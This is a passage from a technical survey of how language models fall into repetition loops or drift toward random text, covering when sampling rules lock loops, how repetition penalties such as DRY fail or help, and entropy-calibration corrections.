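Majumdar also considers a perfect checker that periodically inspects the unfinished text and replaces any deviation with sound text. He proves that such a checker never increases the extra errors caused by drift, and argues that it works best for tasks like programming, where one can detect many errors close to where they occur. But each replacement moves the text closer to the reference, which violates monotonicity, so the proof of the e^(−εL) ceiling does not apply to a system that can go back and repair its text.

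## Repetition loops and when a model can leave them

Repetition loops are the best-understood candidates for a state that a model can never leave. In an exact loop, the text that would continue the loop is known, so anyone who can run the model can calculate its chance of leaving. Whether it can leave depends on both the model and the sampling rule. Even when leaving is possible, the chance can be too small to matter in a run of realistic length.

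### How loops start and strengthen

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. They put up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in each new copy. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. The effect appeared even with strings of random words. It was strongest for sentences that were already probable, including those a model writes under greedy decoding.

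Self-reinforcement explains why a loop persists, but not why it starts. Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in small "student" reasoning models trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so they attribute the extra loops to errors in what the student learned. Looping was also more common on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest competition problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest.

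They then built an artificial task to show how such errors can cause loops. A graph has a start node, a central node and five paths leading out from the centre, with the goal at the end of one path. In the training examples, a walker moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the centre is hard. A model that cannot distinguish the five paths spreads the 0.7 evenly over them, giving each a probability of 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding always chooses it. The transformer they trained often alternated between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in only 5% of cases, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When they shortened the paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops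 almost disappeared.

Loops can also arise when no part of the task is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random each time and returned to the start after each dead end. The trained model gave the paths slightly unequal probabilities, and its top choice stayed the same in 80% of successive visits to the centre. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so the model kept re-entering the same dead ends and found the goal only 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

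A higher temperature therefore works well when the learned probabilities are nearly right, but only hides the problem when they are badly wrong. In a version of the harder task whose training walks included some exploration, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72% of the time.

A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to produce self-reinforcement. When Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks of which one in a thousand only looped, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop went on. When training included no such walks, that probability stayed roughly constant.

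Entering a loop and staying in it are separate risks. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found where each loop began in a Llama model's text, replaced two tokens there with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of outputs dominated by repetition fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling. Many loops therefore depend on a few tokens near the point where the loop begins.

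### When the exit disappears

Chen and Wang leave the start aside and suppose that some span of text has already appeared n times in a row. As long as the model stays in the loop, each token it adds is the next token of that span. The context after any number of repetitions is therefore fixed, and so is the probability that the sampler gives to the next loop token. Multiplying these probabilities over one copy of the span gives Qₙ, the chance of completing another copy after n copies. Starting from k copies, the chance of at least m more is

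Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁.

This is the same survival product S(n), with "still looping" in place of "still coherent". Every number in it can be computed from one pass of the model over the repeated text. In actual sampling, 78.9% of loops survived, compared with a calculated 78.6%.

Under plain sampling, every factor is below 1, so no loop is certain to continue. If each Q is at most a fixed value q below 1, the expected number of further copies is at most q/(1 − q). For example, a loop with a 99% chance of each further repetition continues for 0.99/0.01 = 99 more copies on average, and its chance of continuing for at least 1,000 more is about one in 23,000.

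Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes the 1% chance of leaving the same loop. If the whole copy has probability 0.99, each of its tokens has probability at least 0.99, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors. At every position, the loop token therefore reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p excludes all other tokens and the loop is locked until the token budget ends.

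Chen and Wang prove that this criterion is exact when the top-p threshold is above one half. A position is locked if the loop token's probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise at least one other token remains possible. The threshold must exceed one half to guarantee that a token reaching it is the most likely one. With a threshold of 0.4, the loop token could have probability 0.45 while another token has 0.5, and top-p would keep the other token and discard the loop token. A loop is permanently locked only if every position is locked in every later repetition, so a single open position can be enough for the model to leave the loop.

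Other samplers lock positions under similar conditions. Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop token is the most likely one. Min-p at 0.1 locks it when the loop token is more than ten times as likely as the next most likely token. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p reduces the probability needed to lock a position. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough under top-p 0.9.

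Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated 150 spans per model, including English and Chinese sentences, dialogue lines and code, for up to 200 copies each. No spans locked under plain sampling. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the spans were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. They also compared the criteria with a full calculation on four models, and the results matched at all of the roughly 160,000 positions per model.

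However, removing truncation did not solve the practical problem. Two models generated structured output such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, 53 of 360 generations from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the limit, compared with 59 under its default sampler. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40 and 54. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving Qwen3-8B's loops was about one in 6,300 per repetition, which is little better than zero in a short run.

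### Penalties that stop growing

Sampling programs usually reduce repetition with penalties, which lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A token with probability q has log-odds of ln(q/(1 − q)), so a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2 and a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9. Subtracting d from a token's logit lowers its log-odds by at most d. If its log-odds are still 2.2 or more, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only that token, and the position stays locked.

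A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared. With a penalty of 1, the token at log-odds of 6.9 falls no lower than 5.9, so it stays locked. Any penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which positions must lock. A limit of 1 raises it from 0.9 to 0.961, and a limit of 3 raises it to 0.9945. Repetition often carries models past these levels. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds in the eleven models ranged from 6 to 18.

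A penalty that grows enough does guarantee escape. Let r be the total probability, before any penalty, of tokens that do not yet occur in the context. The penalty does not apply to these tokens, so the loop token's penalized probability is at most q × e^(−d)/r. If d grows without limit while r stays above some fixed positive level, this probability goes to zero. Chen and Wang prove that under top-p the loop then ends with probability 1.

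A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence of a token, so it keeps growing as the token repeats if it counts over an unlimited context. But llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, counts over only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty. In ten of the eleven models, the 64-token version left 56% to 99% of spans locked. The full-context version left none locked at the end.

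In practice, context is finite, so any repetition penalty has a maximum. Whether the model can leave a loop then depends on whether that maximum outweighs how strongly the model favors repeating.

Strong penalties also harm text that needs repetition. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 per occurrence over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the distinct items users had asked for, down from 66%. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model a strong multiplicative penalty, which rescales the logits of used tokens. On one programming task, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. After using the correct command "writeln!", the model started writing "writable!", which does not exist.

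### DRY and its blind spot

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective penalty called DRY, which llama.cpp and other programs for running open models have adopted. DRY penalises a token only if the text already ends by repeating an earlier passage and the token would continue the repetition. At llama.cpp's default settings, the penalty for a match of n tokens is 0.8 × 1.75^(n−2). It rises from 0.8 for a two-token match to about 70 for a ten-token match, which makes long copies almost impossible.

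Some repetition is necessary, though, especially in formatting. DRY therefore stops matching at sequence breakers, which it never penalises. By default, these are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. When Weidmann and colleagues turned the breakers off, DRY wrongly penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often. With the breakers on, DRY reduced by 47% the share of steps that continued an earlier passage of at least four tokens, and by about half in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

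Chen and Wang show that DRY's breakers also cap its penalty. A record such as {"name": "Ann", "age": 30} contains so many breakers (quotation marks and colons) that DRY finds only short matches, however often the record repeats. If the longest stretch without a breaker has g ≥ 3 tokens, the penalty is at most 0.8 × 1.75^(g−3). For six tokens, the cap is 4.3, so any position with log-odds of 6.5 or more stays locked under top-p 0.9. For eight tokens, the cap is 13.1, which is enough to break most loops.

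To test this, they inserted colons at regular intervals in 40 sentences per model. Of the spans that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY when the colons were six tokens apart, and 0.2% did when they were eight apart. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none of 2,843 spans stayed locked. In free generation on six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had no breaker-free stretch longer than seven tokens.

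Their repair counts recurrences instead of measuring length. For each candidate token, the program counts how many times the last 24 tokens, including breakers, have already occurred with that candidate next. Once the count reaches 2, it subtracts a penalty of 0.8 × 3^(count−2), which gives 0.8, 2.4, 7.2, 21.6 and so on. The program applies the larger of this penalty and DRY's own.

The proof assumes that unused tokens keep some minimum probability. It also needs a look-back that is unlimited or long enough to hold several copies of the loop. The program looks back 4,096 tokens, which is enough for loops of up to 678 tokens at the strongest loop preference Chen and Wang measured. With their settings, the bound shows that a loop of 24 to 678 tokens cannot be locked once the context holds seven copies, while shorter loops may need a few more. At an unlocked position, the model still has only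 some chance of leaving the loop, so how soon loops end has to be tested.

Those tests consisted of 1,800 structured generations on five models, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per generation. The accuracy column covers two of the models on two sets of math problems.

| Sampler | Generations with a loop | Loops reaching the limit | Accuracy compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' default | 348 | 319 | – |
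| DRY | 167 | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY with count term | 34 | 0 | 2.1 to 13.6 points lower |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 1.0 lower to 0.2 higher |

DRY's length penalty lowers accuracy because it discourages copies of three tokens or more, and mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions. In one case Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Weidmann and colleagues found almost no loss in accuracy, but they tested a much larger model, on easier problems, with a look-back of 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang shortened their look-back to match, Qwen3-4B recovered 5.0 of the 14.2 points it had lost on the harder problems.

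Sampling penalties cannot distinguish a loop from repetition the user wants. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a passage several times, success fell from above 90% to about 10% under DRY, with or without the count term. In tasks where models had to copy a fixed note into every record, they inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the penalty but made the records wrong. The count term alone recovered about half of the lost copying ability.

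The models got better at escaping loops, but their answers did not improve as much. With the count term added to DRY, no loop reached the limit, but Qwen3-4B produced only 38% of the requested items, up from 34% by default, and Llama-3.1-8B produced 73%, up from 66%. On separate tasks with known answers, where loops were already rare, the combined penalty lowered the score from about 31% to 21% for Qwen and 23% for Llama.

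### How long escape takes

Farid treats the same problem as a physical one, in which random motion eventually carries a particle out of a well. The depth of the well is the logit gap Δ between the loop token and its strongest rival. At low temperature T, the chance of leaving at a given position is roughly

e^(−Δ/T)

for each rival at that distance. This has the form of the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which describes how reactions speed up with temperature. With a gap of 4.2 and one such rival per repetition, a loop lasts about 67 repetitions on average at a temperature of 1, about 4,400 at 0.5, and 1.2 million at 0.3.

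Self-reinforcement widens the logit gap between the repeated text and its alternatives as a loop continues, and the chance of eventual escape depends on how the gap grows. If it grows by at least a fixed amount with every repetition, the escape probabilities shrink geometrically and have a finite sum, so the loop has a nonzero chance of never ending at any temperature. If the gap levels off, the chance of leaving at each repetition stops shrinking and the model eventually escapes with probability 1, although the wait can be very long.

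Logarithmic growth lies in between and gives the loop a critical temperature. If the gap after c repetitions is a constant plus γ ln c, the chance of leaving falls like 1/c^(γ/T). The sum of these chances is finite when T is below the critical temperature γ, so the model may never leave. When T is γ or higher, the sum is infinite and the model is certain to leave eventually.

Farid measured which case applies in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts in each model. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A curve that levels off fit best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. Farid concludes from this evidence that none of these loops would last forever under plain sampling.

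That reading is reasonable, but the runs were only 320 tokens long, and a growing curve fitted a sizeable minority of the loops better. In most of the newer models that Chen and Wang tested, the log-odds were still rising slowly after 200 repetitions. Farid's stronger argument is that real logits are bounded, so the gap must eventually stop growing, but this does not determine how long a model would take to leave the loop.

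Larger models seem to leave loops less easily. Farid calculated the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting 16 repetitions, and it rose from 0.43 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.64 in the one-billion-parameter version. Pipis and colleagues, however, found that larger models within a family loop less often. The two findings are compatible if larger models enter fewer loops but leave them less easily.

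Since the law predicts when a loop will hold, Farid used it to design three controllers for GPT-2. One raises the temperature when it detects a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of generations ending in a loop from 68% to 6%. However, 94% of the outputs still repeated four-token sequences more than nearly all human text does. Another deletes the text back to the start of the loop and samples again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the outputs were still repetitive by the same measure.

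The last controller continuously adjusts the temperature based on measures of how repetitive and unpredictable the text is. Depending on its settings, 21% to 83% of its outputs counted as coherent, compared with 82% when the temperature was fixed at 0.8. Coherent here means only that the text was neither unusually repetitive nor unusually hard for another model to predict. Farid's explanation is that the repetitive text stays in the context and keeps influencing the model, while all three controllers mainly change how randomly the model picks the next token.

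### Loops without repeated wording

The lock theorem depends on exact repetition, which makes the context predictable, so it does not cover a loop whose wording changes even slightly. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The text never repeats exactly because the entry numbers change. The lines are also too short to trigger a count term that requires 24 identical tokens.

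Reasoning models can also repeat an argument in new words. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops, ranging from long division to logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits recur, from statement loops, in which the model keeps returning to the same thought. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, fell into statement loops on 45% of the problems, compared with under 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size. Closed models from 2025 did better but still looped on some problems. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them when it reasoned before answering, and almost all of those loops were numerical.

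Duan and colleagues examined what happens before the text repeats by grouping the sentences in a trace by the model's internal activations, so that sentences with similar meaning tended to fall into the same group. In the trace they plotted, the sequence of groups became periodic well before the wording did, so a penalty on repeated text would act late, if at all.

Suppressing exact loops can reveal this kind of failure. Lazaridis and colleagues altered a few components inside four Gemma 4 models, which cut detected loops on new test runs from 46 to 12 out of 384. When they allowed longer outputs, the remaining failures in the two larger models shifted towards endless self-correction. The models generated thousands of tokens revisiting a fact they could not recall, such as the title of a television episode. The alteration had made the models less prone to repetition but could not supply the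 missing fact.

Lee and colleagues separate entering a loop from staying in it, which suggests a possible form for a broader theorem. It might treat all texts that restate the same thought as a single region and bound the chance of staying inside it. But somebody would have to define which texts belong to the region, and the bound would have to hold for every possible wording, whereas an exact loop has only one wording to check.

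Cycles can also form across separate calls to a model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence repeatedly for 50 rounds, showing the model only the latest version each time. Under greedy decoding, the chains usually settled quickly. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue." and "We start with a prologue." If decoding is fully deterministic and sentence length is limited, the chain must eventually return to an earlier sentence and then repeat the same path. A penalty that searches only the current context cannot detect an alternation like Qwen's, because the version from two rounds earlier is no longer there.

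Sampling produced many more distinct sentences within the 50 rounds. When Geng and colleagues rewrote whole paragraphs with sampling, exact repeats of a paragraph were uncommon, but individual sentences often recurred. Alternating between two models did not prevent this either.

Such a cycle is not necessarily a breakdown. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that repeated paraphrasing settles into a cycle between two forms, and that the models that alternated most strongly tended to preserve more of the original meaning. If a task requires only restating the same content in different words, a model that keeps swapping "begin" and "start" still meets that requirement.

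## Rising randomness in long texts and its correction

Base models, trained only to predict human text, tend to produce increasingly random tokens as they write, until the text stops making sense. This happens when they sample without truncation at a temperature of 1, and it is the opposite of looping, where the text becomes too predictable. A correction can provably remove the drift toward randomness without making the model less accurate, but the exact version is impossible to compute, and it controls randomness only on average.

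### Entropy, log loss and calibration

The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Averaging surprisal over two kinds of text gives two quantities:

H = average of −ln p(token | earlier tokens), over text the model generates

L = average of −ln p(token | earlier tokens), over text people wrote

H is the model's entropy per token, and the entropy rate is the average of H over a long text. L is the log loss, which training minimises. A model is entropy-calibrated when H = L, meaning that its predictions are as uncertain on its own text as on human text.

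In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", the four tokens have surprisals of 0.41, 1.41, 2.41 and 5.41 at a temperature of 1. Their average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is the entropy, 0.86. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among e^0.86 = 2.4 equally likely tokens. If people continue with "mat" 80% of the time, "floor" 15% and "roof" 5%, the log loss is 0.66. This is lower than the entropy, so the model's choices are too random. If people chose with the model's probabilities, the entropy and log loss would be equal.

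A gap at one step may do little harm, but it can grow in a long text because H depends on contexts the model wrote itself, while L depends on contexts written by people.

Human text provides a fairly steady baseline. In 2002 Genzel and Charniak proposed that its entropy per word stays constant through a document, because readers can take in only so much information at a time and writers use that capacity throughout. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, tested this with GPT-2 models on English and Arabic news. Surprisal fell sharply at the start of articles and then mostly levelled off or declined slightly, though the pattern differed in each collection. They found no clear evidence for exact constancy, but calibration requires only that a model's entropy follow its log loss.

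### How an accurate model can drift

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) found that language models often become more uncertain about the next token as they generate long texts. On human text, GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely tokens. On its own long outputs, that number was 61.2. The three other models tested also became more uncertain, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7.

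They also show why a low log loss cannot rule this out. A model could write perfect text but have a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of switching permanently to random words. On human text, the defect adds only about 0.001 to the log loss per token, because the model gives each correct token 99.9% of the probability it should have. But 63% of the model's own 1,000-token texts have turned random by the end. Braverman and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between H and L, but for these numbers the limit is higher than the largest possible entropy.

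### A correction that does not worsen log loss

Their remedy adjusts the probabilities of whole texts. Let s(x) = −ln p(x) be the surprisal of a complete text x. The corrected model is

p_α(x) = p(x)^(1+α) / Z(α),

where Z(α) is the sum of p(x)^(1+α) over every possible text of the given length. A positive α favours texts that were already probable. One then chooses the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text.

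Braverman and colleagues prove that the result is calibrated, and the proof is short. The surprisal of a text under the corrected model is (1+α)s(x) + ln Z(α). Averaged over human texts, this is the corrected model's log loss. Its slope with respect to α is

(average of s over human texts) − (average of s over the corrected model's texts).

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The average of (1+α)s(x) + ln Z(α) is then also the same for both kinds of text. For human text that average is the log loss, and for the corrected model's own text it is the entropy, so H = L. And since α = 0 gives back the original model, the best α cannot have a higher log loss than the original. (The full theorem first mixes in a tiny share of random text, at negligible cost, to keep every probability above a minimum.)

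The theorem also guarantees that closing a gap improves log loss by some minimum amount. For a gap as large as GPT-2's, that minimum is only about 0.004 per token. Training to reduce log loss therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove even a large drift.

Z(α) is hard to compute because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 texts of 1,000 tokens to add up. Lowering the ordinary temperature is easy, but it has a different effect because it adjusts each token without regard to what follows. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A only one continuation is possible, and after B there are 100 equally likely ones. An ordinary temperature of 0.5 leaves A and B at 50% each. With α = 1, the text beginning with A has weight 0.5² = 0.25, and the hundred beginning with B have a combined weight of 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, so the chance of A rises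 to 99%.

That preference for predictable continuations helps if B leads to gibberish, but if A leads into a loop and B into a varied story, it favors the loop. Fitting α to human text limits how strong the preference becomes on average, but any particular run can still end up in a loop.

For practical use, Braverman and colleagues propose looking one step ahead. For each candidate token, the program computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the token after it, and lowers the candidate's probability if that entropy is high. In an LSTM, an older type of network, this reduced the perplexity of long outputs (e raised to their entropy per token) by almost 20 points. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it matches the average one-step-ahead entropy only when all the earlier text is human. It does not cover a context in which the model has generated the last thousand tokens itself.

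They also print a few samples from a corrected transformer. One describes a games company working on "the PlayStation (R) BRAVIA family of video game machines". The sentence is more fluent than the original model's version, but it is factually wrong because Bravia is a brand of television.

### Larger models and the same drift

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether the problem seen in GPT-2 disappears as models improve. They used base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset, and defined the calibration error as the average entropy per token minus the average log loss.

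Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. This entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on the two kinds of prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. The last two columns follow from their fitted exponents.

| Dataset and model families | Exponent | Error left in a model ten times larger | Increase in size needed to halve the error |
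|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 100% | no increase is enough |
| Prose, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 74% | 200-fold |
| Code, Llama 2 and Pythia | about −0.2 | 63% | 32-fold |
| Code, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.35 | 45% | 7-fold |

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with a simple model of derailment. It assumes that producing a token seen only once in training throws the generator off permanently, because it never learned how to continue from there. If the frequency of the token at rank r is proportional to 1/r^a, the chance of producing such a token after m training tokens scales as m^(1/a − 1). The exponent is −0.33 for the code dataset, where a is about 1.5, and close to zero for the prose datasets, where a is close to 1 and more training text keeps introducing new rare tokens. The match with the measured exponents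 is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets, and the researchers call for tests on more.

In the simple model, derailment is permanent, like the "lost" state in the three-state chain. The experiments do not show whether that is realistic, because average randomness could rise either from a growing share of texts that never recover or from all texts becoming slightly more random.

Most people never see this drift, because they use models with a lower temperature, truncation or further training. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8. This reduced entropy, and the temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar across model sizes. But lowering the temperature also raised log loss, which means the model gave less probability to some of what people actually write. This matters little to someone who wants one good answer, but more to someone who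 samples many in the hope that one is right.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, involved the same trade-off. Its effect was stronger in larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. The Llama 3 models were an exception. Tuning seemed to increase their calibration error, though Cao and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured. The danger for tuned models may therefore be that they become more predictable as a text gets longer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) defines a measure of this, the correlation between an output's length and its entropy per token. A negative correlation means that longer outputs are more predictable.

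### Predicting future entropy

Since every practical remedy they tried raised log loss, Cao and colleagues asked whether an efficient procedure could avoid the trade. They prove that one exists if it has access to a good enough predictor. For each candidate token, the predictor estimates F, the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token. The procedure then gives the token a weight of

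p(token)^(1+α) × e^(−αF),

with a separate α for each position. In the example with A and B, F is zero for A and ln 100 for B, so α = 1 gives weights of 0.25 and 0.0025, exactly as the whole-text correction did. In general the formula is only an approximation to that correction.

The procedure works backwards from the last position. It chooses the last α to minimise log loss, trains a predictor for the corrected final step, moves back one position and repeats. The proof follows the same order. Start with a human text and let the corrected model replace the last token, then the last two, and so on until it has written everything. If the predictor's average error is at most δ, and each α is within a tolerance ε of the point where the slope of the log loss is zero, each replacement changes the average surprisal by at most 2δ + (1+α)ε. Over T tokens, the total calibration error is therefore at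 most

2Tδ + the sum of (1+α)ε over all positions,

and log loss is no higher than before. Unlike the one-step lookahead, this covers text the model has written entirely by itself. The error per token does not grow with length if the α values stay bounded, though T has to be fixed in advance. The bound also applies to the total, so too much entropy in one part of a text can cancel too little in another.

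Nobody has built the predictor. The proof assumes that a learning algorithm can fit one to any required accuracy with a reasonable amount of data. As written, the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, or about 51 million for 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens, and each must be trained on data from repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that the trade-off between stability and diversity is avoidable in principle.

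An approximation that looks only four tokens ahead requires less computation. Ahmed and Singh (2026) use it in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, and avoid most of the lookahead computation by ruling out candidates that cannot be selected. Their method solved 85% of a sample of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for greedy decoding, and a GPT-5 judge preferred its stories to those from min-p sampling 58% of the time. Their theorem averages over human contexts, so it has the same limit as the earlier lookahead.

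Ahmed and Singh say their weighting suppresses both repetition and gibberish, but with a single α it can only shift probability in one direction. A positive α lowers the probability of tokens with uncertain continuations, which favours any token that leads into a loop, while a negative α favours tokens that lead towards gibberish.

### Keeping entropy high to delay repetition

Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, start from the opposite concern, that text will repeat itself. They maximize entropy while keeping the average surprisal of the chosen tokens, measured by the model's original probabilities, at or below γ.

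If the program had the model's probabilities for every step in advance, the best policy would be a single fixed temperature. By a standard optimisation argument, maximising entropy under a limit on average surprisal gives each token a probability proportional to p^λ, where p is the model's probability for that token. This is temperature sampling with T = 1/λ, and a single limit for the whole text gives the same λ at every step.

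In practice, the program gets the probabilities one step at a time. At each step, the adaptive rule of Sima and colleagues therefore calculates the fixed temperature that would have used up the budget exactly over the text so far, and uses it for the next token. They prove that the rule's total entropy over n tokens falls short of the best fixed temperature's by at most a constant times R ln n, where R is the furthest that the best fixed temperature's cumulative surprisal strays from the budget at any point in the text. They also prove that no rule without knowledge of the future can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of R, so their rule is close to the best possible.

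How useful this bound is depends on R. If the model's probabilities at each step were independent draws from a fixed, finite collection, R would grow like the square root of n. With all constants set to 1, the shortfall per token would then be about 0.09 after 10,000 tokens and 0.014 after a million. In general, R can grow in proportion to n, and then the rule could lose all the entropy without violating the bound.

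A more serious problem is that the analysis assumes the tokens chosen by the rule do not affect the model's probabilities at later steps. Sima and colleagues make this assumption because the real dependence is hard to describe. But loops depend on that effect, since each copy of a sentence makes the next more likely. The theorem compares temperatures along one fixed sequence of probabilities, whereas in a real run a different temperature would have produced different text and therefore different probabilities.

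The theorem also requires the total variance of the sampled tokens' surprisal to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. When a model is deep in a repetitive loop, almost every token is nearly certain, so the variance almost stops growing. The theorem may then no longer apply, even though it is meant to rule out such loops.

Kac's lemma, a 1947 result about random processes whose statistics do not change over time, links entropy to repetition. Under the lemma, the average time before such a process returns to a given state is one divided by that state's probability. A typical string of k tokens has a probability of about 2^(−kh), where h is the entropy per token in bits, so it recurs after about 2^(kh) steps on average. For a 30-token string, that is about 33,000 steps at half a bit per token and a billion steps at one bit.

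Generated text does not meet the lemma's condition, because the probabilities change with the context. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues accept in a later version of the work, *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, that the lemma "does not apply directly as a derivation" and keep it as motivation. Their proof therefore shows that the rule keeps entropy near its maximum under the stated assumptions, but not that it delays repetition.

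Their experiments have the same gap, because they did not measure how often the text repeated itself or whether it made sense. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,500-token answers to questions that call for long explanations. Average entropy per token was 0.47 at a fixed temperature of 0.7 and 0.56 under the adaptive rule, while the best attainable was 0.67. The texts stayed within the surprisal budget.

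The rule should help somewhat, because a run of nearly certain tokens uses less than the budget, which makes the temperature rise. In the tests, though, the program first discarded every token with a probability below 0.0001. Once the next token of a loop has a probability above 0.9999, every other token falls below that cutoff, so no temperature can break the loop. Loops in some of the models that Chen and Wang tested become that predictable. Without the cutoff, the rule might eventually break the loop, but ordinary text would then resume at the temperature reached during the repetition.

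### Between loops and incoherence

Farid measured the range of temperatures between repetition and incoherence. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each continued 40 prompts for 200 tokens, three times at each of twelve temperatures. He used the same coherence test as for his controllers, with cutoffs at the most repetitive 5% and the most surprising 10% of human passages. In GPT-2, more than half of the texts were loops or repetitive below a temperature of about 0.67, and more than half were incoherent above 0.88. The share of coherent texts peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia, and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9.

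For a single prompt, the coherent range typically covered two of the twelve temperatures. Two prompts in GPT-2 and five in Pythia had no coherent range. Larger Pythia models had a wider range. The small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar peak on 18 school mathematics problems. It reached the answer in 28% of attempts at a temperature of 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. These results come from small models and short texts. If entropy keeps rising with length, as Cao and colleagues found for base models, a temperature that keeps a text of 200 tokens coherent may be too high for one of 20,000.

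Both lines of theory move entropy towards an intermediate level, but from opposite directions. Calibration usually lowers a base model's entropy towards its log loss, while Sima and colleagues raise entropy up to a budget, which they set by hand at 0.7. If they instead set the budget to the model's log loss on human text, generated text would have the same average surprisal under the original model as human text does. Braverman and colleagues' correction satisfies this condition.

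A guarantee of this kind would rule out a system whose output is all loops or all gibberish, but a mixture of the two could still meet it. In the Qwen2.5-14B samples that Cao and colleagues print, a monotonous list of tropical storms has an entropy of 0.55 per token, a string of random characters 7.6, and ordinary prose about 2.5. Output that was 72% storm lists and 28% random characters would also average about 2.5.

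Even a steady entropy at every position would not guarantee coherence. Braverman and colleagues point out that a program that draws each word independently, according to how common it is in English, has an entropy equal to its log loss and never drifts, but its output is incoherent. Its log loss is very high, so a useful guarantee has to combine calibration with a low log loss. Low entropy is not always a fault. One of the lowest figures among the printed samples, 0.07, comes from a fluent and probably memorised passage about an episode of *The Office*.

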